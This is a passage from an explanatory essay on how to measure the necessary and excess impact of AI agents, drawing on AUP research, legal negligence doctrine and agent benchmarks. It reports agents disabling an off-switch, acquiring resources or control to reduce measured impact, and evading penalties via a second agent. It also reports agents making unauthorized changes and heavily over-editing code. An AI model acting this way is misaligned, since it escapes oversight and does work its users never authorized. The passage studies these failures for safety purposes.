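How well the agent knows its own abilities also matters. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which an agent earns points by adding or removing cells on a grid, while other patterns of cells live and die according to fixed rules. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns. At the default settings, with a single auxiliary goal that the agent derived from random exploration, AUP earned 98% of the reward of an agent without the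 penalty and caused just over half the side effects.

AUP reduced side effects less when the auxiliary goal was harder to learn. Across 32 training levels, the side-effect score was 3.01 with the simplest kind of goal, 4.05 with the most complex, and 4.12 without any penalty. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned poor estimates of how well it could achieve the complex goals. If so, AUP barely restrains an agent that estimates its own abilities poorly, and better estimates would change the agent's measured impact even if its methods stayed the same.

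### A budget measured in paperclips

Turner's original 2018 version of AUP scaled the penalty differently. The agent has a device that makes one paperclip on request, and at every step it estimates the penalty for using that device. Turner called this penalty the impact unit. If the designer sets a budget of 10 units, the agent divides every penalty by 10 times the unit. Its task reward never exceeds 1, so a plan that uses more than 10 units is never worth carrying out.

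The size of the unit depends on the agent's situation. Suppose that making a paperclip uses up 0.2% of an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Its budget of 10 units is then 2% of that ability. If the agent becomes a thousand times richer, making a paperclip uses up only 0.0002%, and the budget shrinks to 0.002%. But any other job that uses ordinary resources also takes up a thousand times less of that ability, so the agent can do about as many such jobs within its budget as before.

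Turner therefore predicted that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would have roughly the same impact budget as one with modest hardware. It might still make several times as many paperclips, because each would need less impact. This resembles the result at the start of this section.

The prediction is less convincing for damage that money cannot repair. Suppose that breaking a unique vase reduces an agent's ability to achieve other goals by 1%, whether the agent is rich or poor. That loss is half of the poor agent's budget but 500 times the rich agent's. The rich agent would therefore be extremely careful with the vase and quite relaxed about anything it could cheaply replace, so its behaviour would differ from the poor agent's even if both had the same budget in paperclips.

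Turner considered the extreme case of an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. It could undo anything, so making a paperclip would incur no penalty and the impact unit would be 0. For this case, Turner had added a safeguard that gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01. No task is worth more than 1, so the most capable agent possible would do nothing and complete no tasks. Turner described this result as trivial and not typical of how AUP behaves, and it comes more from the safeguard than from the idea behind AUP.

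Turner expected AUP to be less reliable for weak agents, because they would not understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. For example, a robot that doesn't realize that a broken floor makes it harder to carry parcels will not count that loss. Turner thought that AUP would become fully robust before agents reached human level. The SafeLife results fit his expectation about weak agents, but neither they nor the grid-world tests involved agents anywhere near human level, so they are no evidence that AUP becomes fully robust. By 2021 Turner had become more pessimistic about using AUP to restrain very capable agents, partly because competing developers would be tempted to allow their agents more and more impact.

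### Becoming more capable first

An agent can also acquire skills or tools as part of the task. Robot A owns only a hammer, but it may be able to order other tools. Suppose that ordering a tile lifter and learning to use it has an impact of 2 and lifting the tiles has an impact of 12, for a total of 14. Suppose also that acquiring hatch tools has an impact of 5 and using them has an impact of 3, for a total of 8. If robot A can acquire and use the hatch tools reliably and before the owner's deadline, its minimum is 8, and its excess for breaking the floor rises from 0 to 32.

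These plans belong in the repertoire, since a policy covers the whole task, including any shopping. Let M(B) be the least impact that agent B needs with the skills and tools it already has, and c(A, B) the impact of turning agent A into agent B. Then

$$N(A) = \min_{B} \left[\, c(A,B) + M(B) \,\right]$$

where B ranges over everything A could reliably turn itself into, including A itself at no cost. For a robot with a hammer and no way to order anything, this is just the old minimum. For a software agent that can download tools, write new ones or hire a specialist, the list of possible Bs is long, and "it knew no other way" becomes a much weaker excuse.

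However, some measures put c at or near 0. A count of broken objects doesn't include buying equipment, renting a thousand servers or taking control of the building's plumbing. An agent minimizing that count should acquire as much as it can if this reduces the expected breakage even slightly. Measures that count every departure from the baseline can also reward control. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything there as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. In another, an AI with a series of tasks uses the first to set up a weather-control system, so that its later actions won't disturb the weather.

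AUP does penalize this, because general-purpose resources increase the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. In robot B's table, fitting a second arm has a penalty of 0.25. Suppose the arm would then let the robot lift the tiles more carefully, for a penalty of 0.02. The total is 0.27, far more than the 0.05 for lifting them without it, so robot B should not fit the arm. But a robot with the same estimates that could not lift tiles with one arm would have to choose between fitting the second arm, for a total of 0.27, and using the hammer, for 0.5, so fitting the arm would have the lower penalty.

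Turner expected AUP to allow small, specific self-improvements and to penalize general ones heavily. Making an algorithm slightly better at its task barely affects an agent's other abilities, but a powerful general planning method would improve nearly all of them. Turner suggested measuring the penalty both immediately and after a long wait, and using the larger figure, to catch an agent that gains an ability and gives it up before anyone compares the outcomes. This is reasonable but untested, and Turner acknowledged that the 2018 mathematics could not treat self-improvement formally. The one-step comparison in the off-switch example shows how easily a badly timed measurement can miss a gain.

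In 2020 Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable agents that drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. In the off-switch test, an agent using the simple one-step form of AUP had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while an agent using the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Critics soon pointed out that the new version doesn't penalize lost abilities, so it gives an agent no reason to avoid damaging a floor or a vase. They also found that an agent might evade the penalty by building a second agent to restrain the first.

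For robots like A, whether to count plans that begin by acquiring new tools or abilities depends on whether the measure treats the acquisition itself as impact. If it does, counting these plans gives a fairer minimum, because the robot can't excuse a larger impact by saying it lacked something it could have acquired. If it doesn't, counting them sets a standard that the robot can meet only by first gaining as much control as possible. It would then be safer to leave these plans out, even though this makes the minimum higher.

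## When lack of skill excuses damage

If an agent couldn't have done better, and couldn't have acquired the means to do better, it seems to have a good excuse for the damage it causes. Robot A, which can clear the drain only by breaking the floor, has this excuse in its purest form:

1. An agent deserves a penalty only for its excess impact, the part above its own minimum.
2. The hammer, with an impact of 40, is the gentlest method by which robot A can clear the drain.
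3. Robot A used the hammer.
4. Therefore robot A's excess is 40 − 40 = 0, and it deserves no penalty.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks robot A deserves a penalty must reject one of them. Nobody disputes that it used the hammer. Whether the hammer was its gentlest method depends on what "able" means and on whether the robot could have ordered better tools. But even if it was, the owner can point out that robot A could have stayed in its dock, with an impact of 0. The comparison leaves out that option only because it doesn't clear the drain, so the minimum of 40 applies only if robot A does the job. A rule that penalizes only the excess over that minimum covers how an agent does a job, but not whether it should have taken the job on.

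### When the allowance makes a difference

Let V be what the completed task is worth, and λ the penalty for each point of impact. If the penalty covers the total impact, a policy π that completes the task scores V − λI(π). If it covers only the excess, the score is

$$V - \lambda\,[I(\pi) - N(A)] = V - \lambda I(\pi) + \lambda N(A).$$

The last term is the same for every policy that completes the task, so it cannot change which of them scores highest. Suppose a clear drain is worth 20 and λ is 1. With a penalty on total impact, robot C scores 17 for the hatch, 8 for lifting the tiles and −20 for the hammer. With a penalty on the excess, it scores 20, 11 and −17. Every score is 3 higher, and the hatch still scores 9 more than the next best method. A designer who only wants the robot to pick the best method for a job therefore doesn't need to find N(A), which is difficult.

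Staying in the dock scores 0 under both rules, because the robot earns nothing and changes nothing. The allowance does affect whether the robot acts or stays in the dock.

| Robot | Gentlest method | Score, penalty on total impact | Score, penalty on excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hammer (40) | 20 − 40 = −20, so it stays in the dock | 20 − 0 = 20, so it breaks the floor |
| B | tile lifter (12) | 20 − 12 = 8, so it acts | 20 − 0 = 20, so it acts |
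| C | hatch (3) | 20 − 3 = 17, so it acts | 20 − 0 = 20, so it acts |

With a penalty on total impact, an agent that uses its gentlest method acts only if V is greater than λN(A). With a penalty on the excess, it acts whenever V is greater than 0. The two penalties therefore lead to different choices on tasks worth between 0 and λN(A), a range that extends to 40 for robot A, 12 for robot B and 3 for robot C. The allowance affects the clumsiest agent most, making it take on jobs whose damage outweighs their value.

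This result depends on giving the allowance only to agents that act. If the designer also subtracted N(A) from the impact of doing nothing, robot A would score 40 for staying in its dock and would stay there. Its choices would be the same as with no allowance, although the least skilled robots would score highest for being idle.

An allowance can also be a hard limit, which the agent may not exceed whatever the task is worth. A limit of N(A) lets robot A break the floor, while a limit of 15 for every robot would stop it but let the other two work. Unlike a penalty, a hard limit of N(A) can change an agent's choice of method. Suppose lifting the tiles saved robot C time worth 10 extra points but added 9 points of penalty. The robot would lift them under a penalty, but a limit of 3 would forbid this. A hard limit of N(A) also makes the task impossible if the designer underestimates N(A) even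 slightly. If the designer put robot C's minimum at 2.9, the robot could not do the job.

Finally, the allowance affects how an owner compares agents, because the amount subtracted differs from agent to agent. Suppose robot A breaks the floor, and robot C lifts the tiles even though it could have used the hatch. Robot A has an excess of 0 and robot C has an excess of 9, so an owner who ranks them by excess will prefer robot A, even though it did 28 points more damage.

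### A reward for staying unskilled

Suppose the robots' manufacturer earns whatever its robots score. With a penalty only on excess impact, the best possible score for clearing the drain is 20 for all three robots, so the manufacturer gains nothing by paying to add a tile lifter or a hatch tool to robot A. With a penalty on total impact, the hatch tool would raise robot A's best score from 0, which it gets by staying in its dock, to 17.

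The incentive gets worse when a more capable robot makes mistakes. Suppose robot C uses the hatch on nine jobs out of ten and the hammer by mistake on the tenth. Its average impact is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.7, about a sixth of robot A's 40. But its average excess is 0.1 × (40 − 3) = 3.7, while robot A's is always 0. Under this rule, the manufacturer earns more by selling robot A, which breaks every floor, because it makes 20 per job from robot A and 16.3 from robot C.

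Legal liability is partly meant to create the opposite incentive. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an article on how legal ideas about human agents apply to AI ones, says that holding people liable for unsafe agents is mainly meant to compensate the people those agents harm and to give developers and operators a reason to be more careful. If lack of skill excused the damage, the owner of the broken floor would get nothing, and the manufacturer would have no reason to build a gentler robot.

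### The case for judging agents by their own ability

The usual defence of the excuse is that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. Robot A has no arm that fits through the hatch, which is a good reason not to require it to clear the drain gently. But it could have left the drain alone, so it could still have a duty to decline the job. The defence works better for an agent that cannot tell how crude its methods are, since it cannot know which jobs to decline.

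With λ at 1, a penalty on total impact stops only work that is worth less than the damage it does. This weakens another defence, that a stricter standard would stop useful work. If the blocked drain is about to flood the building and preventing the flood is worth 80, robot A scores 80 − 40 = 40, so it breaks the floor even without an allowance.

The objection is stronger against designers who add a margin of safety. With λ at 3, robot A would score 80 − 120 = −40 for acting, so it would stay in its dock while the building flooded. A hard limit of 15 would also keep it there. Designers who choose rules like these need an exception for emergencies, and one way to provide it is to allow each agent the least impact it needs to complete the task.

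### Necessity in self-defence

Philosophers have also studied this kind of standard, most closely in emergencies. Most hold that defensive force is justified only if it is necessary. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) begins with a simple account on which harm is necessary if the defender could not have averted the threat by inflicting less. Someone who can stop an attacker by breaking his leg may not kill him instead. This account has the same form as N(A), with the defender's options as the repertoire.

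Lazar then asks which options count. In one example, a defender shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier between them. Lazar thinks the killing still counts as necessary, because a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would not have known about the button. If unknown options counted, almost no killing in self-defence would be necessary, since there is nearly always some exact spot where a bullet would disable the attacker without killing them. The physical reading of "able" had a similar problem, since it implied that a coding agent can type any fix that anyone could type. But a defender who overlooks an alternative that a reasonable person would have seen has used unnecessary force, even if the defender believed there was no alternative.

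Lazar also rejects fixed success thresholds. Suppose that shooting the attacker has a 90% chance of working, while disarming them has an 85% chance and breaks only a rib. A rule that considers only options at least as likely to succeed as shooting would allow the defender to kill for a 5-percentage-point higher chance of success. A looser threshold would have the same problem with a different pair of probabilities.

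The same objection applies to the 95% threshold in the definition of N(A), which excludes a hatch method that works 90% of the time. If the task is worth 20, that method scores 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 on average, while lifting the tiles with a 95% success rate scores only 0.95 × 20 − 12 = 7. The threshold makes the minimum easier to define, but it sometimes excludes the better choice.

Lazar replaces the threshold with a comparison between each option and every less harmful one, including doing nothing, and asks whether the extra harm is justified by the extra protection it gives the victims. Robot A has no gentler way to clear the drain than breaking the floor with the hammer, so breaking the floor is necessary in the sense of N(A). But it would fail a test like Lazar's, because compared with staying in the dock, it adds 40 points of impact to gain something worth 20.

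Lazar does consider cases with no harmless option. In one, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a defender who is standing on a pressure pad. If the defender stays still, the pad will fire a lethal dart at the attacker. If the defender steps off, it will fire one that puts the attacker in hospital for a year. Lazar concludes that the defender should step off, but only as the lesser of two wrongs, because a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Similarly, a robot that is already losing its grip on a heavy load should drop it where it will do the least damage, but it may still have been wrong to pick the load up.

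*Necessity and Other-Defence*, a later paper in the same debate, rejects considering only the defender's own options. Suppose X can stop an attack by inflicting either 10 or 5 units of harm, while Y can stop it by inflicting 3. On what the paper calls the agent-centred view, X may inflict 5. On the target-centred view, which the paper defends, nobody may inflict more than 3, as long as Y is able and willing to act. The paper argues that there is no principled reason to ignore what Y could do, because the purpose of defensive harm is to stop the threat and a defender's options are largely a matter of luck.

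By the same reasoning, robot A's hammer is unnecessary if robot C is waiting in the van. The paper accepts that uncertainty limits this argument. A victim who cannot know that a rescuer will come may use more force than turns out to be necessary, and an owner who has never heard of robot C is in a similar position. According to the paper, Michael Robillard supports the agent-centred view by arguing that victims may need to fight back themselves to defend their honour. The paper rejects this argument for people, and it is even weaker for drain-clearing robots.

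The case also differs from self-defence in two ways that count against the excuse. An attacker usually loses some protection against harm by attacking, but the owner of a tiled floor has done nothing to lose that protection. Somebody also chose to send robot A, whereas defenders don't choose to be attacked.

### The muleteer, the haystack and the learner driver

Roman jurists drew much the same line. *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), S. P. Scott's translation of the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, contains both kinds of case under one heading. A person who kills a thief out of fear of death is not liable, but one who could have seized the thief and preferred to kill acted unlawfully. Liability there depends on what the defender could have done. But a mule driver who lacks the skill or strength to hold back the mules is liable if they crush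 someone else's slave. The jurist Gaius explained that people should not undertake anything they know, or ought to know, their weakness will make dangerous to others.

*The Institutes of Justinian* (1913), J. B. Moyle's translation of the emperor's textbook for law students, adds that a driver too weak to hold his mules is liable only if a stronger driver could have held them, since otherwise his weakness made no difference. The standard therefore doesn't depend on the driver's own strength.

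Once the mules had bolted, the driver may have been unable to do anything better, so his excess at that moment could have been 0. Klausberger (2022), in *Is Iniuria autem occidere intellegitur, cuius dolo aut culpa id acciderit*, places the fault earlier, when the driver took on a dangerous activity beyond his abilities. Being weak was not itself a fault. Under the Digest, a porter who drops a heavy load on someone is likewise at fault, because he could have refused to carry so much. These cases depend on the choice between acting and abstaining, which an allowance of N(A) distorts.

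Roman law excused some people for damage they could not help causing. The Digest frees an insane person from liability because someone who is not in their right mind cannot be negligent, and it compares the damage to that done by an animal or by a tile falling from a roof. If robot A can't judge its own skill and didn't choose the job, it may be more like the tile than the mule driver. But the excuse would not extend to whoever sent it. Someone who put a sword in an insane person's hands could face a claim for the resulting damage. Gaius explained that innkeepers and shipowners were liable for damage by their staff because they were to some degree at fault for using the services of bad people. Klausberger adds that a business that gains from using assistants should not leave the public to bear the risks they create.

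English courts adopted a similar standard in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). A man had stacked damp hay without proper ventilation and left it standing after others warned him of the danger. It caught fire and damaged his neighbour's house. As *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts, the court rejected his supposed lack of intelligence as a defence, because a reasonable person would have known that the hay might burn.

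The case is a weaker precedent against robot A than it looks. The man could presumably have pulled the stack apart, so on the reliability reading of "able" his own minimum was low and leaving the stack caused excess impact. His failing was poor judgement, which would have been excused only on the search or prediction reading.

*Nettleship v Weston*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1971, is a harder case because a learner driver may be doing her best. Mrs Weston, a learner, mounted the kerb, damaged a lamp-post and injured her instructor. Lord Denning held that civil law gives no excuse for being a learner, according to *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, a summary from the university PolyU. *Nettleship v Weston*, a digest of the judgment, records that the court applied the same standard to her duty towards the instructor, even though he knew she was learning. Lord Justice Megaw preferred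 the certainty of a general standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard", as quoted in a commentary on the case.

Megaw's reason applies with more force to AI agents, because the least impact they need to complete a task can change with every software update. But the judgment doesn't forbid unskilled people to act. Mrs Weston was free to learn to drive, the instructor had checked her insurance before the lesson, and the court halved his damages because he was partly at fault. The case settled who should bear a loss, whereas a penalty in robot A's score is meant to change what the robot does next time. The penalty compensates nobody unless the robot's owner or manufacturer also has to pay.

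It may also matter who suffers the damage. Australian law once made an exception to the learner's standard. The High Court of Australia described it in 2008 as covering a driver known to be unskilled and a passenger who had volunteered to supervise. An owner who sends robot A knowing about its hammer is like that passenger, and has less cause to complain about damage to the floor than a neighbour whose ceiling comes down.

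### More skill, more to answer for

According to *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016), the standard of care is uniform across the population and rarely varies with a person's skills. When courts do take unusual skill into account, they expect more of the people who have it. In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a collision between a car and a 65-foot truck whose driver had 31 years' experience. Expert witnesses for the injured man testified that an empty trailer takes longer to stop and that truck drivers should slow down by a third on a wet road. The jury found the truck driver 65% responsible. He appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly told the jury to consider the special knowledge and skill of truck drivers.

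The court upheld the verdict. It quoted the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, under which skills or knowledge beyond most people's are "circumstances to be taken into account" in judging whether someone was reasonably careful. The previous *Restatement* stated more directly that the ordinary standard demands a minimum of attention, knowledge and judgement from everyone, and that those who have more must use it reasonably. The truck driver formally owed the same ordinary care as anybody else, but in practice he could be found careless for driving that would have been careful enough for a novice.

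Courts expect more of people with extra skill, but they don't expect less of people who lack ordinary skill. If a competent plumber would lift the tiles, a similar rule for the robots would set each allowance at 12 or at the robot's own minimum, whichever is smaller. Robot A's allowance would fall from 40 to 12, and it would score 20 − (40 − 12) = −8 for breaking the floor, so it would stay in its dock. Giving it a tile lifter would raise its best score from 0 to 20. Adding a hatch tool as well still wouldn't raise the score, because the allowance would fall to 3 along with the impact. The rule would therefore give the manufacturer a reason to raise the robot's skill to the plumber's level, but no further.

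This version is stricter than the law. Courts expect skilled people only to use their skill reasonably, even if they could have caused less damage. A truck driver who slowed down by a third in the rain would probably have met the standard, even if a few drivers could have avoided the crash at full speed.

### Negligence by AI agents

How courts will apply these rules to AI agents matters a good deal because the ordinary law of civil wrongs largely governs the most advanced systems for now, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* would keep the objective standard. It argues that a history of erratic behaviour doesn't excuse a person and should not excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it.

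Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that human performance is too low a standard for tasks that AI can do better, and that many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another. Diamantis proposes comparing a system's injury rate with the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause 4 accidents per million miles and AI drivers cause 2. When AI drives a tenth of all miles, the combined rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. When it drives nine tenths, the rate is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. A system that causes 3 accidents per million miles would pass at first but later count as negligent, even though its own accident rate had not changed.

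Under this standard, lack of skill is no excuse, and firms have a reason to keep improving systems that are below average. But the standard has no equivalent of the rule about unusual skill. A system that causes 2 accidents per million miles when it could have managed 1 would pass in both periods. The standard also depends on counting many similar events, so it would be hard to calculate for an agent that does a different job every day.

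Applying a rising standard to people as well would create the opposite problem. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's argument that if human drivers and self-driving cars were held to one standard, people would find it harder and harder to meet as the cars improved. Eventually, the law would in effect hold people to strict negligence.

The reasonable person standard may be too lenient for very capable agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents could obey existing laws and still do serious harm, because legislators and courts developed those laws without superhuman speed, scale or intelligence in mind. The rule about unusual skill might prevent some of this harm, since it would require such an agent to use the abilities it has. But to apply the rule, a court would have to know what those abilities are.

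Other scholars look mainly at the people behind the agent. Abungu (2026) proposes that courts decide whether anyone owed a duty of care over an autonomous agent by using clear categories that favour injured people. Courts would examine the detailed facts only when deciding whether someone breached that duty and whether the breach caused the harm. Evidence that an agent lacked some skill would then matter mostly to the question of breach, and would not stop a claim at the start.

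Even with clear categories, it may be hard to trace the harm to one of those people. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that when a chatbot drafts an email, the path from the user's request to the result is short and easy to follow. Agents that run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users create long, branching and partly hidden chains of causes, and the article predicts that tort law will struggle with them. Robot A's case is simpler. A court could ask whether the manufacturer had given it a reliable way to recognise jobs beyond its skill and turn them down. That question fits the mule driver's case better than asking whether the robot swung its hammer as gently as it could.

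## What tests show about damage by weaker and stronger agents

Building more skilled robots might seem to solve the problem, since robot C has a much lower minimum than robot A. But the state of the floor depends on what a robot actually does:

$$\text{realized impact} = N(A) + \text{excess impact}$$

Skill can lower the first term, but it can raise or lower the second. If robot C uses the hammer, it leaves as much rubble as robot A.

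New skills also make greater damage possible. Let W(A) be the greatest impact among the policies with which agent A could complete the task. If A′ keeps all of A's policies, then W(A′) ≥ W(A), for the same reason that the minimum cannot rise. Suppose robot C can clear the drain with an impact of anything from 3 to 40. If it learns to use a pneumatic drill, which has an impact of 90, the range becomes 3 to 90. The owner cannot learn from a proof where in that range the robot's impact will fall.

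Most experiments measure only the damage agents actually do. If that damage falls as agents improve, the cause could be that they can complete the task with less damage, that they do less unnecessary damage, or both.

### Half-trained agents in a grid world

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) measured side effects at several stages of training in SafeLife, the grid game in which Turner and colleagues had tested AUP. The agent had to build patterns of living cells in marked places and then reach an exit within 1,000 steps. It neither gained nor lost points for disturbing the green cells already on the board, so it had no reason to spare them unless doing so helped with the task.

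To score the damage, the researchers let the board run for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished, and also ran a copy in which the agent had never acted. They measured how much the green cells on the two boards differed and divided that by the number of green cells in the copy. An agent that leaves the green cells undisturbed scores 0. An agent that destroys four of seven stable green cells scores 4/7, or about 0.57.

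The researchers trained agents with two common learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and tested each agent in 13,000 games.

| Agent | Games passed | Average side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million training steps | 4.3% | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 |
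| Random moves | 9.7% | 0.688 |

All the trained agents did far less damage than the one that moved at random. Further training made the agents better at the game but not clearly safer. The DQN agent's pass rate rose sevenfold between 5 and 30 million training steps, while its side-effect score rose slightly. The PPO agent's side-effect score fell between 5 and 10 million steps, but its pass rate hardly changed.

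The agent with the lowest damage score passed only 4.3% of its games. It probably scored low mainly because it did so little, since it explored about 7% of the board on average, against 15% for the agent that passed 70.9%. An agent that never moved would have scored 0. Per game passed, the weakest agent did about 0.229/0.043 = 5.3 points of damage and the strongest did about 0.243/0.709 = 0.34. That comparison mixes two algorithms as well as two levels of skill, and the scores varied a lot from game to game, with standard deviations of about 0.34. Still, an owner who needs a certain number of drains cleared should prefer the stronger agent, even though the weaker one does slightly less damage per attempt.

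The averages also don't show how damage varied with reward across the PPO agents' games. Damage was very low in games where the agent earned almost no reward, rose until the reward reached about 40% of the maximum, and then fell slowly, becoming very low again in nearly perfect games. Burden and colleagues suspect that in the middling games the agent had only partly learned what to do, and that in some of the worst games it was stuck in a loop, so it touched very little. The pattern was much weaker for the DQN agents. The researchers suggest using an agent's confidence to identify when it should be more cautious.

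None of these agents passed 95% of its games. If the whole set of games counts as one job, necessary impact is undefined for all of them, and their scores come from attempts at a job they could not do reliably.

### Fewer mistakes in office work

Language models have since become reliable at some kinds of ordinary work and now do much less damage in the process. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, June 2026) reports new results on a benchmark of 690 office tasks from 2024. The agent works in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, website statistics and a project board, and a program compares their final state with the correct one. In 2024, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused harmful side effects in 1.9%.

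In the 2024 test, GPT-4 had to write its commands as ordinary text, which another program then tried to interpret, whereas the 2026 models used a structured format that prevents many formatting errors. Styles and Miller also corrected tasks that had been unfair to the agent. When they scored GPT-4 the same way on the old and new versions, its completion rate rose from 49% to 57%. GPT-4-turbo, which they ran under the 2026 conditions, is a fairer starting point. It caused harmful side effects in 22.3% of tasks, so most of the improvement remains when the 2026 models are compared with it.

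Some of the gains over time could come from memorization, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them. Styles and Miller therefore treat the gains as an upper bound on real progress.

The scoring counts each task as a success, a harmless failure or a harmful side effect, so a model that completes 97.7% of the tasks can cause harm in at most 2.3%. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and did harm in about 13 of them, while GPT-4 did harm in slightly under half of its failures. These figures don't support Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Sixteen failures are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that Fable 5 does less damage because it fails less often, not because its failures are less likely to be harmful.

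Some results don't fit the general pattern. GPT-5.4 completed more tasks than the older GPT-4o (78.6% against 69.0%) but also caused harmful side effects slightly more often (16.8% against 15.1%). GPT-5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.5 completed similar shares of tasks (about 60% and 61%), but their side-effect rates were 18.1% and 30.4%.

Every WorkBench task has a solution without harmful side effects. If impact means those side effects, an agent that can reliably find such solutions has a necessary impact of 0. If the 690 tasks count as one job, only three of the 24 models in the 2026 test reach the 95% threshold: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4 couldn't do that job reliably, so its necessary impact for the job is undefined. The fall from 26% to 1.9% therefore shows how much less damage agents do when they can do the work than when they attempt work beyond their ability,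 not a fall in necessary impact.

The errors that disappeared fit this explanation. Earlier models sometimes sent messages to an invented address because they copied the format of an example in a tool's instructions. The best models now look up the real address, although Styles and Miller still saw GPT-5.5 use an example address once. They no longer saw the best models change the wrong calendar event. Reasoning errors have become rarer but still occur. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the percentage growth of one statistic with the raw value of another.

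One remaining failure is of a different kind. A user asked an agent to check whether a colleague had any overdue tasks and, if so, to book a meeting about them. Two tasks were due that day and none was overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway.

### Extra changes in finished work

WorkBench counts that meeting as a failure because the final records must match the correct ones. Many tests check only for the result the user wanted, so they would miss an unrequested change the agent made along the way.

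*Task Success Is Not Enough* compares every change an agent makes to emails, calendars and support tickets with a list of what the user authorized. Eleven models attempted each of its 201 tasks once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorized change. In typical cases, the agent notified people the user had not mentioned, or added a comment to an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer.

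Models with similar success rates differed greatly.

| Model | Runs that met the user's goal | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

The highest rate of unauthorized changes was 4.7 times the lowest. Across all 11 models, the correlation between success rate and rate of unauthorized changes is about 0.07. This is weak evidence about skill in general, because the success rates lie within 10 percentage points of one another, but it shows that a buyer could not use success rates to find the careful models.

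A result on one benchmark may not hold on another. On WorkBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about half of GPT-5.4's side-effect rate (8.8% against 16.8%), but on this benchmark it made unauthorized changes more often than GPT-5.4 (12.4% against 7.5%).

More than half of the runs with unauthorized changes came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward a colleague's email about a plan, and the inbox contains two that fit. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs. On the other, clearer tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of all runs and in 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal.

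These figures measure whether changes were permitted, not whether they did harm, and an extra comment on a ticket may do no damage. If only changes visible outside the organization count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Whether a change was permitted is also partly a matter of opinion. Three people checked a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark's verdict on 72, but reached no majority on others.

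### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

An overseer cannot tell from a list of permitted changes how large a change the task needed. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) created the bugs themselves so that they would know the size of the repair. They introduced one or two small faults into each of 400 short, working Python functions and kept only the versions that failed their tests. Undoing the faults is a small repair, and in half of the functions it changes a single token, meaning a name, number, operator or punctuation mark.

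In one case, the repair needed one changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Both versions passed all the tests.

Zhu and colleagues measured the surplus with a formula that has the same form as excess impact. Let C be the faulty function, G the original correct one and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess is

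$$E(M) = d(M,C) - d(G,C).$$

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. Correcting only that token gives a distance of 1/100 = 0.01. If a model also replaces 20 other tokens, the distance is 21/100 = 0.21 and the excess is 0.20.

Across 50 combinations of models and settings, repairs that passed the tests had an average excess of 0.195. The known repairs had an average distance of 0.017, so the models changed roughly twelve times as much code as they needed to.

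The researchers then also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell to 0.131, with decreases in all 50 combinations, and the share of bugs repaired rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%. The models could therefore have avoided about a third of the excess with the skills they already had. Similarly, models in FixedBench showed more restraint when they were permitted to change nothing. The remaining 0.131 is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from bugs that a model could not locate precisely, which would raise that model's own minimum on the reliability reading.

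Newer models were better at repairing bugs, but only some were more restrained. The table below shows results for models with reasoning off or set to the minimum, without the extra clause.

| Model | Bugs repaired | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 74.0% | 0.278 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0% | 0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.101 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.8% | 0.310 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.397 |
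| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 |

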